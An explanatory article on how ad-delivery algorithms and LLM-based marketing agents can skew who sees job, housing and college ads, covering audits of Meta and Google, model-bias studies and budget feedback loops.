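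The researchers again had to account for differences in qualification, this time academic. They looked for colleges that admitted around half or more of their applicants and offered part-time degrees online, so that neither grades nor distance would rule many people out. Each college also needed at least 5,000 students and active ads on Meta, so that the software would probably have some data about it. This left three for-profit colleges, which the researchers paired with three public ones. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. Both admitted nearly everyone who applied.

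The researchers again used location, this time to infer race. They targeted 15,000 Black voters from one group of North Carolina media markets and 15,000 white voters from another, then repeated every test with the areas swapped. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget, with the objective of sending people to the college's website. The researchers counted reach rather than impressions.

Imana and colleagues first used neutral ads, with a campus picture or logo and nearly identical wording. Then they used ads like those the colleges were running. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' ads more often showed white ones, so the researchers picked an example of each. The last tests covered three private universities that had faced legal action over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry and Grand Canyon were for-profit, and Keiser had become a non-profit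 in 2011. The table gives the results for each audience and its swapped version. A positive gap means that the private college's ad had the larger share of Black viewers.

| Private college and public college | Gap, neutral ads | Gap, colleges' own style of ad |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
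| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |
| DeVry and Colorado State | not tested | 8 and 8 points |
| Grand Canyon and Fort Hays State | not tested | 5 and 5 points |
| Keiser and Arizona State | not tested | 1 and 2 points |

With neutral ads, five of the six gaps were significant, with Z scores between 2.07 and 4.58. The sixth, the two-point gap for American InterContinental, had a Z score of 1.32, below the threshold of 1.64. This threshold was lower than in the job study because the researchers tested for a gap in one direction only. With the colleges' own style of ad, all six gaps for the original pairs were significant, with Z scores from 5.5 to 7.4. The gaps for DeVry and Grand Canyon were also significant, but those for Keiser were not. These conclusions held under the stricter standard used when researchers run several tests at once.

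Strayer's largest gap was between an ad whose audience was 58% Black and the matching Colorado State ad, whose audience was 47% Black, as Imana explained in Castillo (2024), *Meta's Algorithm Targets Black Users With 'Predatory' For-Profit College Ads*. In a further experiment that used Florida and North Carolina instead of media markets, one for-profit ad's audience was 52% Black, then 70% Black when the researchers swapped the states, so auditing a single ad could have produced either figure.

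The neutral ads better isolate how Meta's software treats a college's name and website, and they show a modest effect of two to seven points. The wider gaps also include the effect of the faces in the pictures, which the colleges chose. For American InterContinental, most of the 12 or 13 points appeared only when the ads included faces. Ads with faces are closer to real campaigns, but responsibility for their results is more divided between Meta and the colleges. The DeVry result also needs some caution because the pair is not well matched on selectivity. DeVry admitted 44% of applicants and Colorado State admitted 98%.

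Imana and colleagues acknowledge that family ties to a college or familiarity with its name could make an ad more relevant to one group. They tried to limit this effect by leaving out elite colleges and running the ads outside the colleges' home states. They could not remove it entirely, and a college that has advertised heavily to Black communities for years will probably be better known there. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has since drawn on the study in a lawsuit against Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads*.

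### When people really do respond differently

Once qualification is controlled for, the platforms' remaining defence is that groups respond to ads at different rates, and that ignoring this wastes money. The arithmetic is correct, as Corpus and Koenecke accept. Suppose an employer buys 10,000 impressions for a job ad that men click on 2% of the time and women 1.5% of the time. Showing it only to men brings 200 clicks, while splitting the impressions equally between men and women brings 175, an eighth fewer. In practice, the size of the loss depends heavily on the correction method, as Imana and colleagues found when they compared two in 2025.

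But 75 of those 175 clicks come from women who were interested in the job and would never have heard of it in the first campaign. A lower average rate for women is no reason to think that these women were less interested than the men who clicked. The platform favours men when it bases its predictions about individuals on what similar people have done. It would not need to do so if it could identify interested people individually.

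Imana and colleagues use a standard from computer science called equality of opportunity, which they define for job ads as showing the ad to qualified people at equal rates, whichever group they belong to. An ad for a hospital job that goes only to licensed nurses will reach far more women than men, but it can still meet this standard if male nurses are as likely to see it as female nurses. The standard could be extended to interest. If someone has been searching for driving jobs, that is a good reason to show them one, and an audience selected this way might fairly be mostly men. The researchers could not test either version directly because they lacked the profile and browsing data that Meta has.

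A difference in response is a much weaker reason for showing an ad unequally when earlier exclusion helped to produce that difference. Suppose Black residents rarely click on ads for the forty apartments because landlords in that part of the city used to turn them away. The click rate is real, and a platform that follows it will keep the ads from them. The college ads may have the same problem in reverse. For-profit colleges advertised heavily to Black people, some of whom responded, and software that learns from those responses may now rate the next Black user as a good prospect even if that user has shown no interest in the college. Korolova told DW that "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user whether they are likely to engage."

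Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what people want. In an interview with The Intercept (2024), Korolova said that outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's software reflects a person's true preference, repeats biases in its training data, or optimises for clicks that have little to do with what the person goes on to do. She concluded that Facebook should have to prove that preferences explain the skew. Researchers who cannot see inside the system also cannot show that preferences *don't* explain it, but only the platform can settle much of the question. It could show a job ad to a random sample of qualified men and women and publish how often each group responded. Equal response rates would rule out preferences as the explanation for that ad, though the test would not reveal why any difference in rates arose.

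At that point the decision has to rest partly on what people stand to lose. A woman loses very little by missing an ad for bodybuilding supplements, even if the prediction about her was wrong, but she can lose a lot by missing a job or an apartment. Korolova similarly points out that it is illegal to withhold ads for homes in white neighbourhoods from Black buyers, whatever the history of those neighbourhoods. A true difference in response seems a fair reason for unequal exposure when it comes from people's own recent choices and the offer is minor. For jobs, homes, loans and probably degrees, the average response of other members of a person's group is not enough to justify it.

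Meta's public replies have mostly avoided this argument. In 2021 the company told The Intercept that its system uses many signals to show people "ads they will be most interested in", that it understood the researchers' concerns, and that teams were working on fairness. In 2024 a spokesperson called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said Meta was building technology to make further progress. Meta did not dispute the measurements or offer data on response rates in either statement. Korolova told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that she had seen no noticeable change in delivery since the 2019 experiments. The 2021 gaps may no longer hold in the United States, because they predate Meta's Variance Reduction System, which covers job ads but not ads for colleges.

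### Tests and rulings since 2025

The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. These jobs require different training, so differences in qualification could explain the skew, an objection that Imana and colleagues designed their paired ads to meet. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless ruled against Meta in February 2025 because the company had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the institute's view that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, finding indirect discrimination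 based on sex. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

On Google, skew appears to come from where ads are placed. *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes 61 experiments on the network through which Google places ads on other companies' websites and apps. Job ads reached an audience that was 63% male when they ran across the whole network, which is the default, and 50% male when they ran only on YouTube's website. Changing the gender suggested by the picture had no consistent effect, unlike in the Facebook experiments of 2019. An employer on Google's network may therefore skew its audience by keeping the default placement setting.

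None of this later work repeats the matched-employer test on Facebook or LinkedIn. The 2021 LinkedIn results rest on small samples from a single month, and LinkedIn may have changed its software since. Repeating the test would be inexpensive by the standards of corporate compliance. Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 on ads, though they needed several months to find suitable pairs and design the method.

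## What a marketing agent decides, and how stereotypes enter its choices

The paired audits used plain ads so that any difference in who saw them would come from the platform. Ordinary advertisers want lively ads aimed at promising customers, and some now let a marketing agent choose the words, pictures and audience. The agent's language model learned from human writing and images, including the stereotypes in them, so it could bias a campaign before the platform's auction begins.

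### What agents can do now

Suppose the property manager connects an agent to Meta's advertising server, which follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models use outside data and software. The manager types a request for tenants, and the agent creates the campaign, its ad sets and the ads. According to Levitan and Patel, the agent can also build or delete custom audiences, which are groups of people the advertiser already has data on, such as past customers. It can set up A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad, and request results by age, gender and platform. Race is not among the categories they list. Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, the documentation for the connection, also lists a log of changes to the account, which mirrors the history page in Meta's ordinary dashboard.

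Cedric Yarish, co-founder of the software company AdManage, tried the connection on an account with 270 ads. The agent found every ad in 2.4 seconds and returned five recommendations in under five seconds. Yarish has a product to sell, but no property manager could examine 270 ads nearly that fast.

The manager can limit the agent with rules for each ad account. One rule might let it read results but not change budgets, campaigns or creative, while a looser one might allow changes that a person has approved. Developers can now set these rules for many accounts at once, and Levitan and Patel suggest starting with tight limits and widening them as confidence grows. The rules they describe restrict what the agent can do, but not who sees the ads that result. An agent with permission to edit ads would be allowed to replace the kitchen photograph with one of a young white couple, even if the new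 picture halved the number of Black residents who see the ad.

Meta is building similar abilities into its own products. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company's business assistant is gaining the ability to generate creative, update targeting and change an ad's budget, and that it will also draw on what the advertiser tried in earlier months. Other new tools let an advertiser set up a campaign in conversation and find an audience by describing it in everyday language, according to the Brazilian trade press report *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (Meio & Mensagem, 2026).

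Advantage+, Meta's suite for automated campaigns, leaves the advertiser even less to do. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and text. Meta's software then decides who sees which version, where it appears and at what price. The advertiser's targeting therefore consists of little more than choosing a country, and nearly everything else is decided during delivery.

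Google is more cautious with outside agents. Its MCP server for Google Ads is read-only in the current release, so an agent can use it to analyse campaigns but not to change them. But Google also offers a companion tool that helps coding agents write scripts for Google Ads, including scripts that make changes.

Google's own agents have more freedom. One suggests keywords, creative and groups of ads, and can carry out its suggestions on the advertiser's behalf. In May 2026 Google announced Ask Advisor, a single agent that coordinates the others and is available in a test version for English-language accounts. *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (Google, 2026) gives the example of an advertiser who types "find new customers for my hair care products" and gets a campaign built from product details Google already holds. The request mentions no age, sex or race, so the software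 has to infer what a hair care customer is like.

### Choosing and matching an audience

An agent can narrow an audience without using a stereotype. If the manager asks for more tenants like the current ones, the agent might upload a list of everyone who enquired about the company's other buildings. If Meta accepts such a list for a housing ad, and most of the enquiries came from white residents, most of the new audience will be white too. The list acts as a proxy for race even though the agent chose it for another reason.

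Stereotypes enter when the model judges who would want what an ad offers. The most direct evidence comes from a Microsoft study, *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two language models that rate how well an ad matches a search query. One was Qwen-7B, a small model that the researchers trained further on 700,000 examples of searches and ads. It estimates the probability that an ad is relevant. The other, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, labelled each match good, fair or bad.

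The design is counterfactual, meaning that the researchers changed one detail and held everything else still. They paired a real ad for engineering jobs with an invented search for jobs for males, then with the same search for females. The job is identical in both cases, so a model that judged only relevance should give the same answer. The researchers also tried different words for the same group, such as "women" for "females", to find out how much the wording mattered on its own. These are some of the scores from Qwen-7B:

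| Group named in the search | First ad | Score | Second ad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females | Engineering jobs | 0.270 | Nursing jobs | 0.871 |
| Women | Engineering jobs | 0.369 | Nursing jobs | 0.862 |
| Males | Engineering jobs | 0.867 | Nursing jobs | 0.246 |
| White people | Luxury houses | 0.625 | Low-cost houses | 0.611 |
| Black people | Luxury houses | 0.538 | Low-cost houses | 0.819 |
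| African Americans | Luxury houses | 0.585 | Low-cost houses | 0.868 |

To protect commercial information, Wang and colleagues shifted the published scores by undisclosed constants. If they shifted both engineering scores by the same amount, the gap of about 0.6 between men and women is real. But the shift changes the ratio between the scores, so they don't show that the model rated the ad three times as relevant for men as for women.

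The result for gender and occupation is the strongest in the study. Changing "females" to "women" moved the engineering score by only 0.1, far less than changing it to "males" did, and the nursing scores show the same pattern in reverse. The result for low-cost houses also holds when the wording changes, because "Black people" and "African Americans" both scored at least 0.2 above "White people". The evidence for luxury houses is weaker, because the largest racial gap was 0.09 and replacing "Black people" with "African Americans" closed about half of it.

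Some of the other scores are reason to be wary of any single comparison. The engineering ad scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", which describe roughly the same group. Each score comes from one ad and one phrase, and the model produces the same score every time, so repeating the test would not average out an odd effect of a particular word.

GPT-4o's ratings followed the stereotype about occupations. In ten attempts, it rated the engineering ad a bad match for females seven times and never for males. It rated the nursing ad a bad match for males all ten times and never for females. The researchers altered these counts slightly for confidentiality and chose cases with large differences, so the counts indicate the direction of the bias but not how often it occurs.

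The two models gave opposite results for loan ads. GPT-4o rated an ad for personal loans of up to $100,000 as a good match for males every time and only a fair match for females. Qwen-7B gave the same ad a slightly higher score for females, 0.930 against 0.893, and ads for small loans followed the same pattern in each model. The results for race also differed, as Qwen-7B scored engineering jobs and luxury houses lower for Black people than for white people, while GPT-4o labelled both more favourably for Black people. A lender could therefore reverse the direction of a bias by switching its agent to another model, and would learn little about the new model from an audit of the old one.

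The effect on a person searching for a home depends on how the platform uses the score. If the published figures are taken at face value and a search engine drops every ad scoring below 0.5, the engineering ad would appear for "males" but not for "females". The ad for low-cost houses would appear for both white and Black people, so the 0.2 gap in its scores would have no effect unless the search engine also used the score to rank ads. Wang and colleagues measured the scores but not what happened afterwards.

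Wang and colleagues had to invent the searches because real ones rarely mention race or gender, which limits how often this bias could affect someone using a search engine. A marketing agent is more likely to encounter such words, since an advertiser may describe customers as "working mothers" or "young men", and the agent may write such a description itself. But the researchers tested models as judges of relevance for a platform, not as agents working for an advertiser, so applying their findings to marketing agents is an inference.

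The same problem arises more commonly through language. The researchers took 2,000 pairs of searches and ads from real logs and translated them into Chinese and Finnish. Qwen-7B's average score was 66.7% in English, 71.3% in Finnish and 54.4% in Chinese, though the meaning was the same. GPT-4o instead rated the Finnish pairs more harshly, labelling 11.2% of them bad, compared with 7.1% of the Chinese ones. Some of GPT-4o's inconsistency has nothing to do with translation, since it gave identical English pairs the same label 94.6% of the time when it rated them twice, but agreement fell to 83.7% for Chinese and 81.8% for Finnish. Language is an obvious proxy for national origin, a protected characteristic under the Fair Housing Act, so an apartment ad that scores worse in Chinese raises a concern about discrimination even if nobody mentions where a tenant was born.

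Wang and colleagues tested remedies for a different bias, toward well-known companies, and left remedies for the demographic bias to future work. Both models rated a set of 878 employment ads more favourably when the ads carried the name of a larger job site than when they carried the name of a smaller rival. Hiding the company's name barely reduced Qwen-7B's accuracy when the person searching had not asked for a particular company, but made the model less accurate when the person had.

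*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that such habits persist in models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The study used GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, to play 20 invented people from each of several groups, each with a name, background and personality. Each simulated person chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or by texting the provider. In 20 situations of this kind, simulated Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for simulated white, Black and Asian people.

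An agent that tested the apartment ad on simulated residents could absorb assumptions like these. It might conclude that some groups dislike online booking pages and spend the money on other groups. However, the study did not run an advertising campaign, and it deliberately searched for bias. The researchers discarded situations that produced little difference between groups and let the model rewrite them up to three times. The 506 cases they collected show that a recent model still makes stereotyped choices in a wide range of settings, but not how often.

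Housing has a version of this problem called steering, in which an estate agent guides people toward different neighbourhoods according to race. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) found evidence of steering in GPT-4's housing recommendations. GPT-4 is even older than GPT-4o, and recommending a neighbourhood to a home seeker is a different task from choosing who should hear about an apartment. But both tasks rely on the same association between race and place, so a model that makes it when recommending neighbourhoods may well make it when choosing an audience.

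### Writing for men and women

Once the agent has identified an audience, it writes the ad, often in several versions, perhaps one for young professionals and one for retired couples. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examined how language models write for different audiences. Islam asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write short messages for or against fossil fuels, and gave them the reader's sex, age group and region of the United States, along with a theme such as patriotism or the economy. Each model wrote 440 messages, half for men and half for women.

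The clearest difference was in how certain the messages sounded. For each one, Islam counted the words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and the words that hedge, such as "might" and "could", and computed:

certainty score = (certain words − hedging words) / (certain words + hedging words)

The score runs from −1, when every such word is a hedge, to 1, when none is. GPT-4o's messages averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women. The gap was about the same size in the other two models and statistically significant in all three. So the models hedged more than they asserted for both men and women, and hedged somewhat more for women.

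Other measures were less consistent. Islam combined the certainty score, a measure of how active the verbs were and a count of commands into an index of persuasive force. The index was significantly higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but not in Mistral Large. Messages for women contained slightly more commands than messages for men in all three models, which does not fit a simple pattern of bold messages for men and gentle ones for women. Islam's published averages for the components also do not add up to the averages for the index, so the certainty result, which does not depend on the index, is more reliable.

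Word choice followed more familiar stereotypes. GPT-4o used "innovator" and "success" disproportionately for men, and "comfort" and "home" for women. One Mistral message for men over 65 recommended clean energy as a way to "save cash for fishing trips". In a smaller test without regions or themes, warm words such as "caring" were heavily over-represented in messages for people over 65, but this is weak evidence because the test had only four messages per age group from each model.

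Individual messages varied far more than the averages. Mistral Large wrote messages for older women that scored 2.3 on the index and messages for older men that scored −1.8, but its average scores for men and women differed by less than 0.1. A property manager who read a few of these ads would be unlikely to notice a pattern that emerges only across hundreds of them.

For the apartments, this finding does not by itself show that the audience would be skewed. The models wrote differently because Islam told them whom they were writing for. An agent that writes a single headline for all adults within 15 miles has no such instruction, although it may form its own idea of the likely tenant. Wording may also have little direct effect on delivery, since the text made hardly any difference to who saw the ads that Ali and colleagues studied in 2019. It could still affect delivery indirectly if women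 respond less to a hesitant message and the platform learns from their response. That is conjecture, because Islam measured the language and not its effect on readers.

### Whose face goes in the picture

The manager's photograph of a kitchen has no people in it, but an agent that generates pictures may add a smiling tenant, who will have an apparent race, sex and age. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) studied which faces image generators produce and which faces language models prefer.

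In a large collection of existing ads made by human advertisers, software classified 73% of the people as white and 64% as men. Three image generators, given short advertising messages, produced lower shares of white people, at 56% for Flux, 60% for DALL-E 3 and 70% for AuraFlow. The share of men fell slightly with Flux but rose to 75% with DALL-E 3 and 84% with AuraFlow. Moving from people to software therefore does not make every kind of imbalance worse.

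When a language model, Llama 3, first expanded the short message into a detailed description of an ad, the share of white people in AuraFlow's pictures fell from 70% to 43%, while the share of Black people rose from 8% to 18%. The share of men fell from 84% to 62%. A marketing agent would often do the same kind of expansion to turn a one-line brief into full instructions for an image generator, so the faces in an ad can depend on text that the advertiser never reads.

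Aghazadeh and Kovashka then generated an ad and edited the person in it to change race or gender, aiming to keep everything else the same. They showed the versions in pairs to language models that can read images and asked which was more persuasive. With six racial groups, an unbiased judge would pick each about 17% of the time. GPT-4o picked the white person 27% of the time, far more often than it picked any other group. A Qwen model picked the white person 22% of the time, and a model called InternVL did so 18% of the time, barely above an equal share.

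The models' explanations were sometimes openly stereotyped. InternVL chose a picture of a white woman over an otherwise identical picture of a Black woman because the white woman looked "more elegant". Other explanations described women as elegant and men as strong and reliable. GPT-4o and InternVL chose women more often, while the Qwen model chose men more often.

The preference for white faces disappeared when the judges read a description instead of looking at the picture. White people then won least often in all three model families. Aghazadeh and Kovashka suggest that developers have worked to reduce racial bias in text but have not yet done the same for images. That is plausible, though the text-only figures look less reliable. They add up to well under 100%, and several are repeated under a second model, possibly because of a copying error. If the contrast is real, an agent that inspects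 finished pictures could choose differently from one that picks a photograph by its caption, even if both use the same model.

These tests covered products such as clothes and cars, not homes or jobs, and the judges were AI models rather than customers. A preference for white faces might be a poor guide to what sells, but an agent that trusts it would still act on it.

The face in an ad affects who sees it. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, an experiment on Facebook that varied the age, gender and race of the person pictured. They used stock photographs and computer-generated faces, which let them change a person's apparent race or age while keeping much else constant. Facebook showed pictures of Black people more to Black users and pictures of older people more to older users, but it showed pictures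 of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

Imana and colleagues' 2024 study of college ads supports the same conclusion, since the racial gaps widened when the pictures showed faces. The effect may now be smaller for apartment ads in the United States, because Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System after Kaplan and colleagues ran their tests.

### The untested link between model and audience

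Together, these findings suggest how an agent could skew the audience for the forty apartments. A language model rates a picture with a white tenant as more persuasive, the agent puts that picture in the campaign, and Meta's software shows it to more white residents. Aghazadeh and Kovashka tested the model's preference, and Kaplan and colleagues tested the platform's response to a face. But nobody appears to have tested the step in between, whether an agent with a real brief and real tools acts on the preferences its model shows in a laboratory comparison.

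Stereotypes might not affect the agent's choice of pictures for a housing ad. Many housing ads show rooms, not people, and the manager may supply the photographs. An agent that can run A/B tests may rely on the results instead of its own judgement. Its developer may also have instructed it to vary the people in its pictures.

Even if the agent acts on a preference, the average effect could be modest. In an invented example, suppose that Meta delivers the ad with a white tenant to an audience that is 40% Black, and the ad with a Black tenant to one that is 50% Black. If marketers chose between the pictures at random, the average audience over many campaigns would be 45% Black. If agents chose the white tenant 70% of the time, the average would fall only to 43%. Any preference for the white tenant that falls short of certainty would move the average only part of the way to 40%.

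An average can hide differences between buildings, though, because each building gets one audience or the other. A model may also make nearly the same choice every time it gets a similar brief. If hundreds of landlords use agents built on that model, residents in one city could repeatedly face the same skew. Human marketers also have prejudices, but they are less likely to share all of them.

An agent should be compared with the person it replaces. People chose the faces in the existing ads that Aghazadeh and Kovashka examined, and those ads were whiter than the output of any of the image generators. People also chose the faces in the college ads. An agent with measurable stereotypes could still produce a fairer campaign than a marketer with stronger ones, but none of these studies compared the two on the same brief.

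There also seems to be no published study in which researchers let an agent run an advertising campaign and recorded who saw the ads. The claim that agents add their own skew is therefore an inference from separate tests of parts of the process. The inference is reasonable for pictures of people, because studies have tested both the pictures that models prefer and how platforms respond to them. It is weak for wording, because the one experiment on how text affects delivery found little effect. For the choice of audience, it rests on judgements of relevance, and nobody has yet observed an agent turn these into a targeting decision.

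The age of the models adds to the uncertainty. GPT-4o, used in the studies of relevance, wording and images, was released in May 2024, and the versions of Llama and Mistral that Islam used date from the end of that year. Agents that manage campaigns in late 2026 may run on much newer models, and the opposite results for loans show that a finding about one model may not hold for another. Meta may be better placed than outside researchers to find out which models these agents use, because it asks every agent that connects to its advertising systems to identify itself by name and version, and recommends that the agent also name its underlying language model.

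## How learning from results enlarges small differences

Results can correct an agent that starts a campaign with a stereotype. If the agent assumes that Spanish speakers have little interest in the forty apartments, and they then book plenty of viewings, the bookings are good evidence that it was wrong. But results can also mislead the agent, because it learns most about the people it spends most on. A small difference at the start, or a run of bad luck, can then grow into a large gap in who sees the ad.

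The agent spends money on several segments, which are parts of a campaign with their own budgets, such as different audiences or versions of an ad. It counts the conversions in each segment (for the apartments, booked viewings), moves money toward the segments that did best, and repeats the process.

### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose the agent runs the apartment ad in English and in Spanish and initially gives each version half the budget. Of the people who click the English version, 2.2% book a viewing, compared with 2.0% for the Spanish version. Clicks cost the same for both. Each week, the agent divides the budget in proportion to the previous week's bookings.

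That sounds reasonable, and many people would do the same by hand. But a version's bookings depend on its budget as well as its conversion rate, so the rule multiplies each version's share of the money by its rate. The agent then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

new English share = (old English share × 2.2) / (old English share × 2.2 + old Spanish share × 2.0)

After the first week, the English version gets 52.4% of the money. In the second week it has both the higher rate and the larger budget, so its share rises again. After n weeks, the ratio of English to Spanish spending is (2.2/2.0)ⁿ, or 1.1ⁿ.

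| Rounds | English share | Spanish share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |
| 40 | 98% | 2% |

After 20 rounds, the Spanish version has lost about three-quarters of its budget, but the manager has gained very little. The new split brings 21.7 bookings per 1,000 clicks, compared with 21 from an even split.

The loop can also compound price differences that arise in the platform's auction. If both versions convert at the same rate but Spanish clicks cost 10% more, each dollar spent on the English version buys 10% more bookings, and the budget shifts exactly as it does when conversion rates differ.

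The result depends heavily on the two rates never changing. In practice, an advertiser who keeps spending on one segment tends to run out of the keenest people in it. Suppose that a version's rate falls by 0.1 percentage points for every ten points of budget it gains, and rises by the same amount for every ten it loses. The loop then stops at a budget split of 60 to 40, where both versions convert at 2.1%.

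The example also assumes that the agent measures the rates exactly. To distinguish 2.2% from 2.0% reliably, by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 80,000 clicks on each version. With 500 clicks a week on each, it would expect 11 and 10 bookings, and the Spanish version would often come out ahead by chance. A real agent may therefore magnify a chance difference in favour of either version. A marketer who reviews the budget weekly takes nearly five months to complete 20 rounds, while an agent that reviews it hourly takes less than a day and has far less data for each decision.

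Forced exploration limits the loop by reserving some money for every segment, whatever the results. If the agent always divides 20% of the budget equally and allocates the rest by the previous week's bookings, the English share never rises above about 59%, because the reserve produces Spanish bookings every week and these count in the next division. The same reserve limits the loop less if the agent instead keeps a running score for each version, multiplies it by the conversion rate every week and uses the scores to divide the other 80%. The English share then reaches 80% after 20 rounds and approaches 90%. A stricter alternative is to fix each group's share of the budget in advance, as Corpus and Koenecke did for men and women on Google. The loop can then move money within a group but not between groups.

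### Losing a segment by chance

Now suppose both versions convert 2% of clicks into bookings. The agent gives each a one-week trial and drops any version that brings no bookings. The city has fewer Spanish speakers, so the English version gets 100 clicks and the Spanish version gets 50.

The chance that n clicks bring no bookings is 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% for the English version and 36% for the Spanish one. The agent will drop only the Spanish version in about 32% of such campaigns and only the English version in about 8%. This difference arises purely because there are fewer Spanish speakers.

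This mistake is harder to undo than a reduced budget. A version with 13% of the money still attracts some clicks, which could show that it should get more, but a version with no money attracts none, so the agent never finds out that it was wrong. The errors also accumulate if the agent repeats the trial every month. After six trials, the English version has a 43% chance of still running, compared with 7% for the Spanish version.

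The agent could avoid most of this by giving each version the same number of clicks instead of the same number of days. With 150 clicks, the chance of dropping a version that converts at 2% is just under 5%. The Spanish trial would then take three weeks, and an agent told to cut waste quickly might not wait that long.

### Arrest ads and uncommon names

Platforms also learn from results, which may have contributed to a well-known case of skew involving people's names. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for the full names of 2,184 people on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. Each person had a first name given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and some of these ads suggested that the person had been arrested. A search for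 "Latanya Sweeney" produced one such ad, although Sweeney found no arrest record under that name.

On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's ads for names associated with Black people and 48% of those for names associated with white people. On Google.com, the shares of ads suggesting an arrest were 92% and 80% respectively, though the 80% is based on only 66 ads. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name. The person at risk is the one whose name an employer or landlord searches for, rather than the one who sees the ad.

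Sweeney described a loop that could produce such a pattern. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same search. Google showed them equally often at first, then gave more weight to the ones that drew more clicks. If people clicked on "arrested?" more often when it appeared beside Black names, Google would show it beside those names more often. But Sweeney had no data on clicks and left open whether the cause was the advertiser, Google or the public. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names.

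Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, studied the question as advertisers, which gave them figures that Sweeney lacked. They combined Sweeney's first names with common last names and ran 865 Google campaigns, one for each full name. Every campaign showed the same ad for government jobs and offered up to $10 a click. After six weeks, Google still considered 22% of the campaigns for Black names eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names.

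Click rates could not explain the gap, because they averaged 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. Lambrecht and Tucker explain it by Google learning more slowly about names that people searched for less. The average white-name campaign received 88 impressions, and the average Black-name campaign received 13. Google had assigned a quality score to 95% of the white-name campaigns but only 74% of the Black-name ones. Every score it assigned was low, which usually ended the campaign, so the ad kept appearing beside Black names largely because Google had not yet collected enough data to reject it.

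The statistical support for this account is good but incomplete. When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for how often people searched for each name, the gap fell from about 11 percentage points to under five and was no longer statistically significant. They also say rivals' bids played only a small part, but controlling for bids alone cut the gap to 6.5 points, so price may have mattered more than they suggest.

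They argue that the result is unfair because members of the smaller group are more likely to see a bad ad. Suppose Google needs to show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before rejecting it for that group. In a group of 300 Black people, a third will see the ad, compared with about 3% in a group of 3,000 white people, so each member of the smaller group is ten times as likely to see it.

The study explains how a pattern like Sweeney's can arise, but it does not prove that the same process caused the one she found. Sweeney found differences in which text appeared, whereas Lambrecht and Tucker measured how long a single ad remained eligible. Slow learning could account for the arrest ads only if Google was going to reject them once it had more clicks to judge by. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that other causes, such as deliberate choices by advertisers, may have contributed.

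A smaller test shows that slow learning can also help a group. Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information about employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" along with the name of a religion. Within a day, Google had given the "Jewish" and "Muslim" campaigns low quality scores, after 18 and 20 impressions, and made them ineligible to run. Most of the campaigns for other faiths had received two impressions or fewer and remained eligible. Useful information therefore disappeared first for the groups searching for it most. The test was tiny, but Google also judged the ads on very little data. An ad that 5% of people click on will get no clicks in 20 impressions more than a third of the time.

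The apartment example involves the same shortage of data but has a different outcome. The agent drops the Spanish version because it counts a lack of bookings as failure, while Google kept showing the ad beside uncommon names because it did not yet have enough evidence. A small group may therefore see too little of a good ad or too much of a bad one, depending on what the software does when it has little data.

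### Who bears the cost of testing

Computer scientists study this problem as the "multi-armed bandit", in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull costs money and provides information about that machine. The gambler's regret is the difference between what the best machine would have paid and what the gambler actually won. An agent that divides a budget among versions of an ad faces much the same choice between using the version that has done best so far and testing the others.

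Most research on fair bandits concerns how an algorithm chooses among the options, not how different groups fare as a result, according to *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025). *Optimal Traffic Allocation for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2025) defines fairness as an even spread of impressions among the advertised items, a standard that a platform could meet perfectly while showing every ad only to men.

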